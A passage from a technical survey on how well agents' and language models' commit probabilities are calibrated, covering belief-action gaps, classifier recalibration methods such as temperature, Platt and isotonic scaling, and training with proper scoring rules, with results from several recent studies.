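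A policy may also fail to use a belief that a probe can find. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the relevant hidden variable stays decodable in the layers where a language model forms its action, yet the model fails to act well on it. The model also fails to act well on beliefs it has already stated, so a faulty probe can't be the whole explanation.

In a grid experiment, Okcu and colleagues used a readout of a model's activations late in its reasoning to predict how decided it was. The readout's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. The researchers also tried to change the model's choice by editing its activations. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no better than adding a random direction. Replacing the whole stretch of activity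 with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Other edits might work better, but these results show that an accurate probe doesn't necessarily reveal what controls the action. A probe also has its own calibration, so a calibrated probe is little evidence that the commit logits are calibrated.

Stated confidence is easier to obtain because it needs no access to the network. Experiments published in June 2026 compared it with token probabilities. Language models answered a question, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. Across four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted the decision to commit much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Calibrated token probabilities showed the opposite pattern and predicted correctness better. When the researchers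 removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness.

This result suggests that answer probabilities are better evidence of correctness, and stated confidence is better evidence of what the model will do next. It doesn't show that raw commit logits are calibrated, because the token probabilities were recalibrated before the comparison. The models also decided whether to commit in a separate step after answering, whereas an ordinary two-urn policy uses a single softmax to choose between naming an urn and drawing.

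*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes stated beliefs part of the agent. One language model writes claims about the environment with labels ranging from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model uses those claims to choose actions, without seeing the full history. The stated beliefs improved during an episode as evidence came in, with their Brier score falling from 0.40 to 0.28.

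In training, the belief model's claims were graded against the true state of the environment. Sin and colleagues point out that this can reward guessing. If the cylinder is equally likely to be under either of two cups, a claim that correctly guesses the cup scores better than a claim that both remain possible. Better labels don't guarantee better commit logits, because the second model could become saturated even when given perfectly calibrated claims.

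### Acting against a stated belief

Sin and colleagues used their simulated puzzles to separate errors in belief from errors in stopping. They had three vision-language models write a belief line before each action, listing the possible answers, such as cups 2 and 4. The simulator checked each line and action against the exact posterior, again using 0.95 as the threshold for sufficient evidence.

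Before training, the models often answered while their own belief line still listed several possibilities, even though their instructions told them to commit only once the evidence identified the answer. On turns when the belief line listed several possibilities and the evidence was insufficient, they committed 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

The researchers then trained the models to choose actions that were probable under a teacher policy with access to the exact posterior. An answer given too early received a much lower reward than an unnecessary extra look, even if the answer was right. The reward did not depend on the belief line. After this training, the models committed to an answer on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their belief line named several answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.1 percentage points compared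 with the original models. Rewarding only correct answers lowered accuracy by 1.0 points with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO.

Better reading of the evidence could also have raised accuracy, so the researchers split the gain into two parts. On unseen games of the kinds used in training, answering with more evidence added 26.7 points, while lower accuracy at the same level of evidence subtracted 8.5. On simulated household tasks that the models had not trained on, answering with more evidence added 31.8 points, and higher accuracy at the same level of evidence added 0.3. Training therefore mainly corrected the stopping rule. The belief lines were not consistently more accurate afterward, and each look added about as much evidence as before.

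The training also sometimes caused the opposite problem, in which models failed to stop and answer. In Minesweeper, the trained models answered in only 3% to 16% of episodes and kept taking steps that added no evidence.

Rewarding accurate belief lines directly did not help. With this extra reward, when one of the models named a single answer in its belief line, it committed on 98% of the turns where the evidence allowed only one answer and 95% of the turns where the evidence still allowed several. When the reward scored only the action, the figures were 66% and 32%, so the model was better at holding back when the evidence did not support its line.

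The belief line is a list, so it can't show whether a model considers one answer slightly or much more likely than another. The experiment also didn't measure commit logits, but the exact posterior gives the probabilities that calibrated logits would have implied. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the average posterior probability of its chosen answer on the unseen games rose from 0.215 to 0.446. If its confidence had been 1 throughout, waiting for more evidence would have lowered its ECE from about 0.79 to 0.55 without making its logits better calibrated.

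### Measuring the gap between belief and action

Okcu and colleagues measure the mismatch between belief and action with the belief-action gap, R. It is the expected value of the best action under the agent's estimated belief, minus the expected value of the action the agent took. In the two-urn task, an agent that gives A a probability of 0.927 has a gap of zero if it names A and a gap of 0.854 − (−0.854) = 1.708 if it names B.

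They separated this gap from the value of perfect information, I, which is how much the agent could gain on average by learning the truth before acting. For the two-urn agent, I is 1 − 0.854 = 0.146, the same as the value of the reviewer's look inside the urn. R and I add up to the agent's expected regret, which is how much worse its action is on average than the one it would take if it knew the truth.

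They estimated these quantities for 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in the grid world, using probes for its beliefs and inferring from its moves how much it valued each position. They compared moves that the model made without reasoning with moves that it made after reasoning:

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
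| Expected regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The model's moves became more consistent with its decoded belief, even though that belief became less precise. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped in some way other than by making the model's belief about its location more precise. Changes in its reported beliefs did not explain the changes in its preferred move either. The preferred move changed during reasoning in 682 cases, and the accuracy of the model's reports about its surroundings changed in only 14 of them.

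The fall in R may partly reflect the method. In held-out tests, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Inaccurate values can make a sensible move look like a mistake, so the method may have overestimated R before reasoning. Also, because the grid was fully visible to the model, a diffuse decoded belief could mean that the probe read the activations poorly, not that the model was uncertain.

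R depends on which action the agent takes, not on how probable that action was. The fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is therefore not a fall in calibration error, and a completely saturated policy can have a gap of zero.

### Confident captures in chess

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) measured the confidence a language model stated as it acted. The model played a chess variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The game's log contained the true location.

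Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares to which it had given a probability of at least 0.5, and only one of the captured pieces was royal. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with 2 of 14 and 4 of 8, but these samples are too small to rank the models reliably. With a larger token budget, Gemini 3 Flash went from 7 of 24 to 4 of 10, but these samples are also too small to show an improvement.

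Captures are a biased sample, because opponents are less likely to leave a royal piece exposed. The task may also have been nearly impossible. Once the rules no longer determined the royal piece's location, no predictor that Joshi tested reliably beat assigning equal probabilities to all the opponent's pieces, not even a tracker with access to the game's internal state. If the location was unpredictable, the model could not be expected to find the piece, but it should have spread its probability over many pieces instead of being highly confident.

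Joshi distinguishes calibration from consistency between belief and action. Of 91 captures, 73.6% were on squares the model had not listed as possible locations of the royal piece. Some of these captures may have been sensible for ordinary chess reasons, and the model had to list only its leading candidates. In one game, the model gave 70% and 20% to two squares, captured a piece on a third, and won because that piece was royal. Someone who looked only at the result would miss the model's mistaken belief.

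This experiment uses stated probabilities rather than commit probabilities. Even the move logits would not provide an implicit posterior, because capturing a piece isn't a claim that it is royal. Measuring q would require a separate action in which the model names the royal piece and earns a reward for being right.

### Committing on invented evidence

A model can change whether it answers without changing its stated belief much. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 language models questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could answer with a probability, search for more information or decline, and Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment.

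The models committed in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators. But the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 percentage points.

The indicators in that comparison were real, and a separate experiment tested whether they needed to be. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a sparse display, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% when every number on the panel came from the wrong date. On average, then, they responded to the appearance of evidence about as strongly as to real evidence. Three models accounted for most of the effect, while four never committed under any panel and three nearly always did.

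The models seemed able to recognise that the questions were unpredictable. When Aggarwal told them to classify the question before acting, the rate at which they committed to an answer with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. On questions that the panel could answer, the models were almost always right. This suggests that the fault lies more in how they decide whether to answer than in how they judge the evidence.

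Most of these commitments were low-confidence predictions. With the full panel, models gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50% in only 7.5% of cases. An answer of 52% to an unpredictable question is nearly calibrated, even if declining would have been better. But the stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always answering 50%. When models put the probability of a price rise between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35.3% of the time. The ECE was 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten, so an evaluator could have called the same answers slightly or badly miscalibrated depending on the number of bins.

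In the two-urn task, a similar change would raise the total probability that the agent names either urn but barely change its stated probability of A. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to q, because Aggarwal recorded the models' choices and stated probabilities but not the logits behind them. Those logits could have saturated while the stated probabilities stayed near 50%.

### Giving the agent the exact posterior

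An evaluator can test whether an agent's beliefs are wrong by giving it the exact posterior. If the agent then stops well, but stops badly when it works from raw signals, its stopping rule is probably sound and its inference is probably at fault.

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested a gpt-4o agent on the tiger problem, with the usual payoffs and 85% reliable listening. One version of the agent saw only the latest observation. Another kept a written summary of its belief. A third received the exact posterior from a separate program, but not the history or any advice about when to open a door.

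The first two versions opened a door without listening in all 40 episodes. They relied on a single signal that was 85% reliable and were right 80% of the time. At a belief of 85%, opening a door loses 6.5 points on average, so even an agent with the correct belief should have listened. The version with the exact posterior listened 1.45 times on average and was right 95% of the time.

Giving the model the posterior clearly changed when it acted, but the reason is less certain. The written summaries scored exactly as a 50–50 belief would, but the researchers also coded summaries without readable probabilities as 50–50. The model may have failed to form a usable belief, or it may have formed one but needed it stated as a number before acting on it.

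The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In a separate run of 25 episodes with the exact posterior, the success rate was 84% and the average return was −9.23, compared with an average return of +3.06 in the main run. In a larger task that involved attacking a computer network, the exact posterior gave no clear advantage in reward.

Chattopadhayay and Halder scored the beliefs and the actions but not the probabilities that gpt-4o gave to the two doors, so their result leaves open whether the commit probability q would follow the posterior on the screen. A model could wait until that posterior reached 0.97 and then open the door with a q of 0.9999.

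## Correcting the commit probability with methods made for classifiers

If an agent's commit probability, q, doesn't match observed frequencies, an evaluator can leave the network unchanged and fit a function that turns each q into a better estimate. Several methods developed for classifiers do this, and they also work on a policy because they need only scores and outcomes. For the two-urn agent, the score is the difference between its commit logits, z = z_A − z_B, and the outcome is whether urn A was in play.

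### Four ways to fit a correction

Temperature scaling divides z by one number, T, before applying the sigmoid function. The evaluator chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on answers not used to train the network. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away from 0.5. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as a way to calibrate neural networks. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the formula to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether forecasts were calibrated.

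Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, also adds a constant, b, so the corrected probability is sigmoid(az + b). The constant can remove a general lean towards A or B. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, distinguishes this from a version that uses the probability in place of z. The second version works poorly for a saturated policy, because probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.99999 are almost equal, while their logits are 8.1 and 11.5.

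Histogram binning sorts the answers into bins by q and replaces each q with the share of cases in its bin in which A was true. Isotonic regression derives its bins from the data. It orders the answers by q, starts with each outcome (1 if A was true, 0 if not) as its own group, and merges neighboring groups whenever the later one has a lower average. The result is a step function that never decreases. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the probabilities, but that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling.

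Guo and colleagues compared these methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, histogram binning reduced it to 2.7%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. On the one task with two answers, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, each method reduced the ECE from 6.6% to between 1.6% and 2.0%.

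Their explanation for the overconfidence resembles saturation. Once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, it keeps lowering its loss by becoming more confident, which makes its probabilities on new examples less accurate.

### Correcting the two-urn agents

The agent trained with an entropy bonus at τ = 1 answers at a lead of 3 with q = 0.847, while the exact posterior, p, is 0.927. Dividing its logit difference by 0.672 corrects this. Any of the four methods would make the same correction, because the agent has only one level of confidence and each method would replace it with the observed accuracy.

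The methods differ once the agent answers at several leads. The next table uses the secret random deadlines described earlier, which force some answers at leads of 0, 1 and 2. The last row gives the average distance from p:

| Lead when the agent answers | Share of answers | Exact posterior p | Uncorrected q | T = 0.672 | T = 0.804 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
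| 1 | 41% | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.767 | 0.730 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.845 | 0.799 | 0.886 | 0.848 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.927 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 0.893 |
| Average error | | | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.019 |

The temperature that perfectly calibrated voluntary answers makes calibration on this wider set worse than no correction. The best single temperature for this set is 0.804, which leaves the agent overconfident at a lead of 1 and underconfident at a lead of 3. No single temperature can calibrate every lead, because the logit difference is linear in p and the log odds are not. The correct temperature is 0.944 at a lead of 1, 0.814 at a lead of 2 and 0.672 at a lead of 3.

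Isotonic regression gives each lead its own value, so with unlimited data its error would be zero. With 300 answers, chance variation gives it an average error of roughly 0.036, compared with 0.024 for a fitted temperature. With 3,000 answers, isotonic regression is the better choice, with an average error of about 0.012 compared with 0.020. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found a similar pattern in 2,184 experiments with two-answer classifiers. Curves with one, two or three parameters did about equally well on small calibration sets, and the three-parameter curve did best on larger ones.

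The result of histogram binning depends on where the bin boundaries fall. With bins 0.2 wide, leads of 1 and 2 share a bin and both get a probability of 0.753. The ECE would be zero, but a reviewer could no longer tell the two kinds of answer apart by their probability.

Temperature scaling is exact for the memoryless agent that keeps guessing until it is right. The odds its policy implies are the square root of the true odds, so dividing its log-odds by 0.5 corrects them at every lead.

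When the stakes are unequal, calibration needs the constant term in Platt scaling. Suppose the penalty for wrongly naming A is 9 and the agent stops at a lead of 3 on either side. Its q is then 0.755 if A leads and 0.0001 if B leads, while the exact posteriors are 0.927 and 0.073. Platt scaling with a = 0.496 and b = 1.98 recovers both posteriors. If the two cases are equally common, the best single temperature is 2.70, which lowers 0.755 to 0.603, further from 0.927. The log loss falls from 0.515 to 0.408, but the average error rises from 0.123 to 0.182. This happens because temperature scaling minimises log loss, which the very confident "B" answers dominate.

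Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes which answer has the higher probability. This keeps a classifier's accuracy the same, but it is an obstacle here because the correction sometimes has to reverse the ranking of the two answers. When A leads by 1, this agent favours B because a wrong "A" is penalised so heavily, and its q is 0.168. The Platt correction raises q to 0.767, reasonably close to the exact 0.700. The agent should still name B, even though the corrected probability is higher for A.

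A small calibration set can also produce a nonsensical temperature. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if every answer in the set is right, the log loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit makes the agent completely certain. With a set of 30 answers, an agent that is right 92.7% of the time has a 10% chance of getting them all right. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which would prevent this but would also rule out the 0.672 that corrects the underconfident agent. They also suggest a slight penalty on extreme fits, which would still allow that temperature.

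### What a correction can recover after saturation

Saturated logits can still contain information. At τ = 0.1, the two-urn agent's logit differences are ten times as large as at τ = 1, so dividing them by 6.72 restores 0.927 at a lead of 3. The evaluator must have saved the logits, because at leads of 4 and 5, q rounds to exactly 1 when stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log-probabilities of the answers work as well as the logits.

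*Safety-Flag* (2026) benchmarks language models that label content as safe or unsafe. All the general-purpose models were overconfident, and the best temperatures for correcting them ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9 reduces a logit difference of 9, which implies a probability of 0.9999, to a difference of 1, which implies 0.73. These corrections reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the ranking of the answers by confidence. That ranking was already useful, since for all six models the token probabilities were better than the other confidence measures at picking out doubtful answers for a human reviewer.

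An agent trained for reward alone may or may not assign higher q to answers that are more likely to be correct. Suppose the two-urn agent trains with random deadlines and gets 10,000 updates at each lead, with the earlier learning rate of 0.1. Its q would be 0.9994 at a lead of 1, 0.9996 at a lead of 2 and 0.9997 at a lead of 3. Because q rises with the probability of being correct, isotonic regression could recover the true values of 0.700, 0.845 and 0.927 from enough answers. A single temperature could not, because the logits at the three leads would have to be divided by 8.7, 4.7 and 3.2.

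Now suppose the agent answers at a lead of 1 three times as often as at each of the other leads, and so gets 30,000 updates there. Its q at a lead of 1 rises to 0.9998, so it is most confident when its evidence is weakest. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of the q values, so it merges all three leads and gives every answer a probability of 0.774. This probability is calibrated, but a reviewer can't use it to decide which answers to check.

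Sometimes a model's probabilities barely rank the questions, as with the simple GRPO model in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, which always answered 0.01 or 0.99. A correction could lower 0.99 to the frequency of "yes" among the questions that received it, but it could not separate a question with a 55% chance of "yes" from one with a 95% chance if the model answered 0.99 to both.

### How current classifiers fare

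Many recent image classifiers are underconfident, unlike the overconfident networks of 2017. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three current designs were underconfident on ordinary test images. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. It reduced the ECE of an older design, the Vision Transformer, only from 0.038 to 0.021. Isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling on every design they tested. The networks in a 2026 study of brain scans, *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor MRI Triage*, were also underconfident. Temperature scaling, with an average fitted temperature of 0.62, reduced their ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02.

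Temperature scaling works less well when training has weighted one kind of mistake more heavily. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company, trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome. The weighting pushed many predictions towards 0 or 1, and temperature scaling failed to correct them. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models. An agent with unequal payoffs is in a similar position, since its training also makes one kind of mistake count for more.

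All these results depend on the calibration data resembling the cases the system will meet, an assumption that Guo and colleagues state explicitly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on clear satellite images and then added heavy simulated cloud. On the cloudy images, one model's ECE was 0.400 without the correction and 0.403 with it. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling could make calibration worse, raising the ECE of a model called EVA by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two most severe levels of image corruption. EVA was underconfident on clean images. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which had already offset part of that underconfidence, so a correction fitted on clean images overshot.

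Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks and tested them on more realistic changes, such as new hospitals and scanners. For a single network, adding a few images unrelated to the task to the calibration set was the most effective remedy. Better calibration on the changed images often came with worse calibration on the original kind.

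### Where a policy differs from a classifier

The formulas carry over unchanged, but four differences affect how an evaluator should use them:

| | Ordinary classifier | Policy that commits to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Log loss, lowest on average at the true probability | Reward, which favours a q of 0 or 1 unless another term opposes it |
| Who chooses the test cases | The evaluator | The agent, through its stopping rule |
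| Do stakes enter the score? | Usually not; a user applies them afterwards | Yes, through the payoffs in training |
| Effect of using the corrected score | Usually none on the next input | It can change the answers and the states the agent reaches |

The agent chooses when to answer, so the evaluator should fit one correction on answers the agent chose to give and another on forced answers. The payoffs also affect the score, so a correction fitted under one set of payoffs may be wrong under another. An agent trained with several penalties might need a different constant for each.

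Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, do something similar with stated confidence. They ask a language model the same mathematics question with five prompts, ranging from cautious to confident, and fit a Platt correction with one shared slope and a separate constant for each prompt. They then combine the results and pick the answer with the most support. They fit a second Platt correction to that answer's share of the support, because the share may not match how often the chosen answers are right. On one difficult set of problems, the ECE was 0.056, compared with 0.133 for averaging the stated confidences, but accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

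### What happens when someone uses the corrected score

If the corrected probability goes only to a reviewer, the agent behaves as before. The reviewer who accepted every answer at 0.99 would now see 0.927 and pay to look inside the urn. Correction also lets the reviewer compare agents. At a lead of 3, the agents trained with τ = 1 and τ = 0.1 have raw probabilities of 0.847 and almost 1, but correction changes both to 0.927. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses corrected confidence this way to estimate which of several models is most likely to be right on a given problem.

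Feeding the corrected probability back into the agent can reduce its accuracy. A saturated agent that samples its answers is right 92.7% of the time at a lead of 3. If it samples from the corrected probability instead, it becomes a probability matcher and its accuracy drops to 86.5%.

If the agent uses its corrected probability to decide when to stop, refitting the temperature can make it alternate between two stopping points. Suppose a designer fits T = 0.672 to the entropy-bonus agent's answers at a lead of 3, then has the agent answer as soon as its corrected confidence reaches 0.88. At a lead of 2 that confidence is 0.886, so the agent now stops there and is right only 84.5% of the time. Refitting to these answers gives T = 0.814, which lowers the confidence at a lead of 2 to 0.845. The agent then waits for a lead of 3, where its confidence is 0.891. A third fit gives T = 0.672 again,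 and the agent goes back to stopping at a lead of 2.

Refitting on the latest answers would therefore alternate between two temperatures forever. The designer can prevent this by collecting answers at both leads, for example with random deadlines, and fitting a correction flexible enough to be accurate at both. The correction still needs a new test after any change to sampling or stopping, because the agent's record under the old rule may not describe the states it reaches under the new one.

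The evaluator should also split the data by episode. If one step of an episode is in the calibration set and the next is in the test set, the two share an outcome and most of their evidence, so a flexible correction can look better than it is. As with the bootstrap, episodes that start from the same puzzle should stay together. When data are scarce, cross-fitting can use all of them. Xu and colleagues divide some of their problems into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested every part.

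### Commit confidence in diffusion language models

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to testing recalibration at commitment. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once, and in standard decoding they never change a token after committing to it. Oh, Kim and colleagues recorded a model's partial solutions to school mathematics problems and compared three ways to predict whether the final answer would be right.

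The first was commit confidence, the geometric mean of the probabilities the tokens had when the model committed to them. For the second, they asked the model whether its partial solution was correct and applied a softmax to the logits for "Yes" and "No", which is the same calculation as q. The third was a verifier, a version of the model that they trained to predict success from its internal activity. They fitted a separate Platt correction for each on development data, then tested all three on 1,209 partial and finished solutions to 300 other problems:

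| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit confidence | 0.186 | 0.033 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.625 |
| "Yes" or "No" | 0.288 | 0.079 | 0.305 | 0.229 | 0.589 |
| Learned verifier | 0.093 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.110 | 0.909 |

On a larger set of 20,744 states from sampled solutions, the verifier's ECE fell from 0.095 to 0.021.

After correction, commit confidence has nearly as low an ECE as the verifier, but it is far less useful. About two thirds of the model's answers were right, so a forecaster that gave every state that probability would have a Brier score of about 0.22. Corrected commit confidence does no better. The correction didn't change the AUROC of any signal, because Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order.

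The pooled figures also don't show errors at particular stages. In the later unfinished solutions, the ECE was still 0.226 for corrected commit confidence and 0.265 for the "Yes" or "No" question. An evaluator who cares about calibration at the moment of commitment should therefore fit and test the correction on data from that moment.

Part of the verifier's original error comes from its training, in which Oh and colleagues gave right and wrong solutions equal total weight. A score of 0.5 therefore means that a solution is about as likely to be right as the average solution. Since most solutions were right, 0.5 is too low as a probability, and the constant in Platt scaling can correct it.

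They also tested what happens when the model acts on the score. When the score was low, the model wrote four alternatives to its latest block of text and kept the best-scoring version. Predicted success was within 2.4 percentage points of actual success at all five thresholds, though the 95% intervals extended to almost 8 points. That test allowed one rewrite, but the full system allows up to three, each starting from text that earlier rewrites may have changed. The researchers don't claim that the corrected scores stay calibrated over repeated rewrites. The model had learned by imitating worked solutions, so the study doesn't show how well Platt scaling would correct a policy saturated by rewards.

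### Image classification as a sequence of decisions

*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (Kallel, Tölle and colleagues, April 2026) trains an image classifier with reinforcement learning. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all categories. At each step, a recurrent network takes the image and the current probabilities and outputs new ones. The reward is the increase in the log probability of the correct label. A value estimate predicts how much improvement remains, and at test time the agent stops when that estimate is zero or less.

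The action here is the set of probabilities, so there are no commit logits to convert. The logarithmic reward also removes the push towards certainty. Kallel and colleagues prove that the best policy's probabilities approach the true ones as its actions become less random.

They compared the agent with a supervised classifier built on the same image network. The agent could either use its average prediction at each step or sample one. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

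| Dataset | Supervised classifier | Agent, average prediction | Agent, sampled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 88.6% / 0.049 | 92.6% / 0.030 | 89.0% / 0.030 |
| ImageWoof (dog breeds) | 82.1% / 0.085 | 85.3% / 0.038 | 82.8% / 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10N (40% of training labels wrong) | 75.4% / 0.176 | 73.6% / 0.284 | 64.1% / 0.051 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 88.6% / 0.091 | 89.7% / 0.079 | 88.6% / 0.072 |

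Sampling lowered the ECE on eight of the ten datasets but usually reduced accuracy somewhat. PneumoniaMNIST is the only dataset with two possible answers, and the differences there are within the margin of error. Two supervised systems that also learned when to stop had about the same ECE as the ordinary classifier, so learned stopping doesn't explain the better results elsewhere.

The agent's calibration depended heavily on when training ended. Its accuracy rose faster than its confidence, so early in training it was badly underconfident, with an ECE above 0.6. The table uses the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. When Kallel and colleagues chose the most accurate version instead, the ECE for average predictions on one set of tissue images rose from 0.069 to 0.404.

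Unlike draws from an urn, this agent's extra steps add computation but no new evidence, because it has the whole image from the start. Kallel and colleagues left temperature scaling for future work. On ImageWoof, the agent's average predictions were mildly underconfident in most bins, so a temperature slightly below 1 would probably improve them.

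## Training a policy to give calibrated commit probabilities

Recalibration does not bring the policy's own commit probability, q, closer to the exact posterior, p. Developers can instead train the policy so that q itself is correct, mainly by using a proper scoring rule, such as log loss or the Brier score, as a reward.

### Scoring rules as rewards

Suppose an agent gives probability q to an answer that is correct with probability p. If its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, the average reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. If the reward is instead the negative of the Brier score, the average reward is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², and its slope is 2(p − q), which is also zero only at q = p.

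For an agent that samples its answers, the right-or-wrong reward has no such peak and keeps rising until q reaches 1. For the two-urn agent at a lead of 3, where p = 0.927, the average rewards are:

| q | Right-or-wrong reward | Log score | Negative Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.512 | −0.324 | −0.084 |
| 0.927 | 0.729 | −0.261 | −0.068 |
| 0.990 | 0.837 | −0.345 | −0.072 |
| 0.999 | 0.852 | −0.505 | −0.073 |

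The log score again penalises overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does.

Most reinforcement learning programs treat the reward as a fixed number and make the sampled action more or less likely. In that setting, a policy learns calibrated probabilities if its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave to the answer it named. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes this reward in an open reimplementation of the training behind Jev, whose actual training method is not public. Suppose that at a lead of 3, A is right with probability 0.927 but the policy names it with probability q = 0.99. Naming A then earns 0.927 − 0.99 = −0.063 on average and naming B earns 0.073 − 0.01 = +0.063, so training shifts probability towards B. At q = 0.927 both averages are zero and the shift stops. On average, this update follows half the gradient of the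 Brier score, summed over the two answers.

The program must treat the subtracted probability as a constant when it computes the gradient. An optimiser choosing q to maximise the average of this reward would settle at (2p + 1)/4, or 0.71 here, because lowering q also reduces the amount subtracted.

*Narrow Decision Models* recommends reinforcement learning only when the trainer sees the outcome of the chosen action but not the outcomes of the alternatives. If the trainer knows the correct label, directly minimising the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. In a task with two answers, A and B, if A is wrong then B must be correct, so the trainer always has the label and needs reinforcement learning only for the decision about when to stop.

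*SanSi* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, using a reward that includes the model's own probability, with supervised training on a model that repeats a computation before choosing among fixed options. In three runs, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with the reward, and 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with a supervised loss. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward can therefore calibrate a model about as well as supervised training.

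Other parts of training can distort a proper reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) subtracts the average reward of each group of responses but does not otherwise rescale the rewards. It also omits a KL penalty, because the penalty would sacrifice some forecast quality to keep the model close to the old policy. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) examines a recipe that combines a scoring-rule reward with a supervised loss and divides the reward term by the spread of the rewards. That spread shrinks as training reduces the random noise it adds to the predictions, so the noisy reward term gradually dominates the supervised loss.

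A calibrated policy that samples its answers loses some accuracy, as probability matching does, but it keeps the less likely answers available for later learning. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives the example of problems that a model can't yet tell apart, 70% of which have the answer A and 30% the answer B. A calibrated policy sometimes produces B, so it can still learn from correct B answers once it can distinguish the two kinds of problem. A majority vote over several samples recovers the lost accuracy.

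### A corrective loss on the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues apply a similar idea to the answer token of a language model. They train the reasoning with GRPO as usual, but train the answer token only with a cross-entropy loss. The target for this loss gives all the probability to the model's answer if it was right, and spreads the probability evenly over the possible answers if it was wrong.

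They don't use the true answer as the target after a mistake, because that could teach the model to write reasoning that supports one answer and then name another. The even target reduces confidence without reversing the answer, but the loss is no longer proper. Suppose there are two answers, and the model names A, which is right with probability p. The average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) × ½[log q + log(1 − q)]

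The total weight on log q is p + (1 − p)/2, so the loss is lowest at q = (1 + p)/2. At p = 0.927, the best q is 0.964. The model should therefore stay overconfident by (1 − p)/2, or half its error rate. The two tests with "Safe" and "Unsafe" labels allow a comparison with this prediction (all figures are percentages):

| Test | Model | Accuracy: GRPO / corrective loss | ECE: GRPO / corrective loss | Predicted ECE |
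|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 87.80 / 88.55 | 12.20 / 8.67 | 5.73 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4B | 88.98 / 89.56 | 11.00 / 7.11 | 5.22 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8B | 88.81 / 88.47 | 10.68 / 7.11 | 5.77 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 79.78 / 80.00 | 20.22 / 15.48 | 10.00 |
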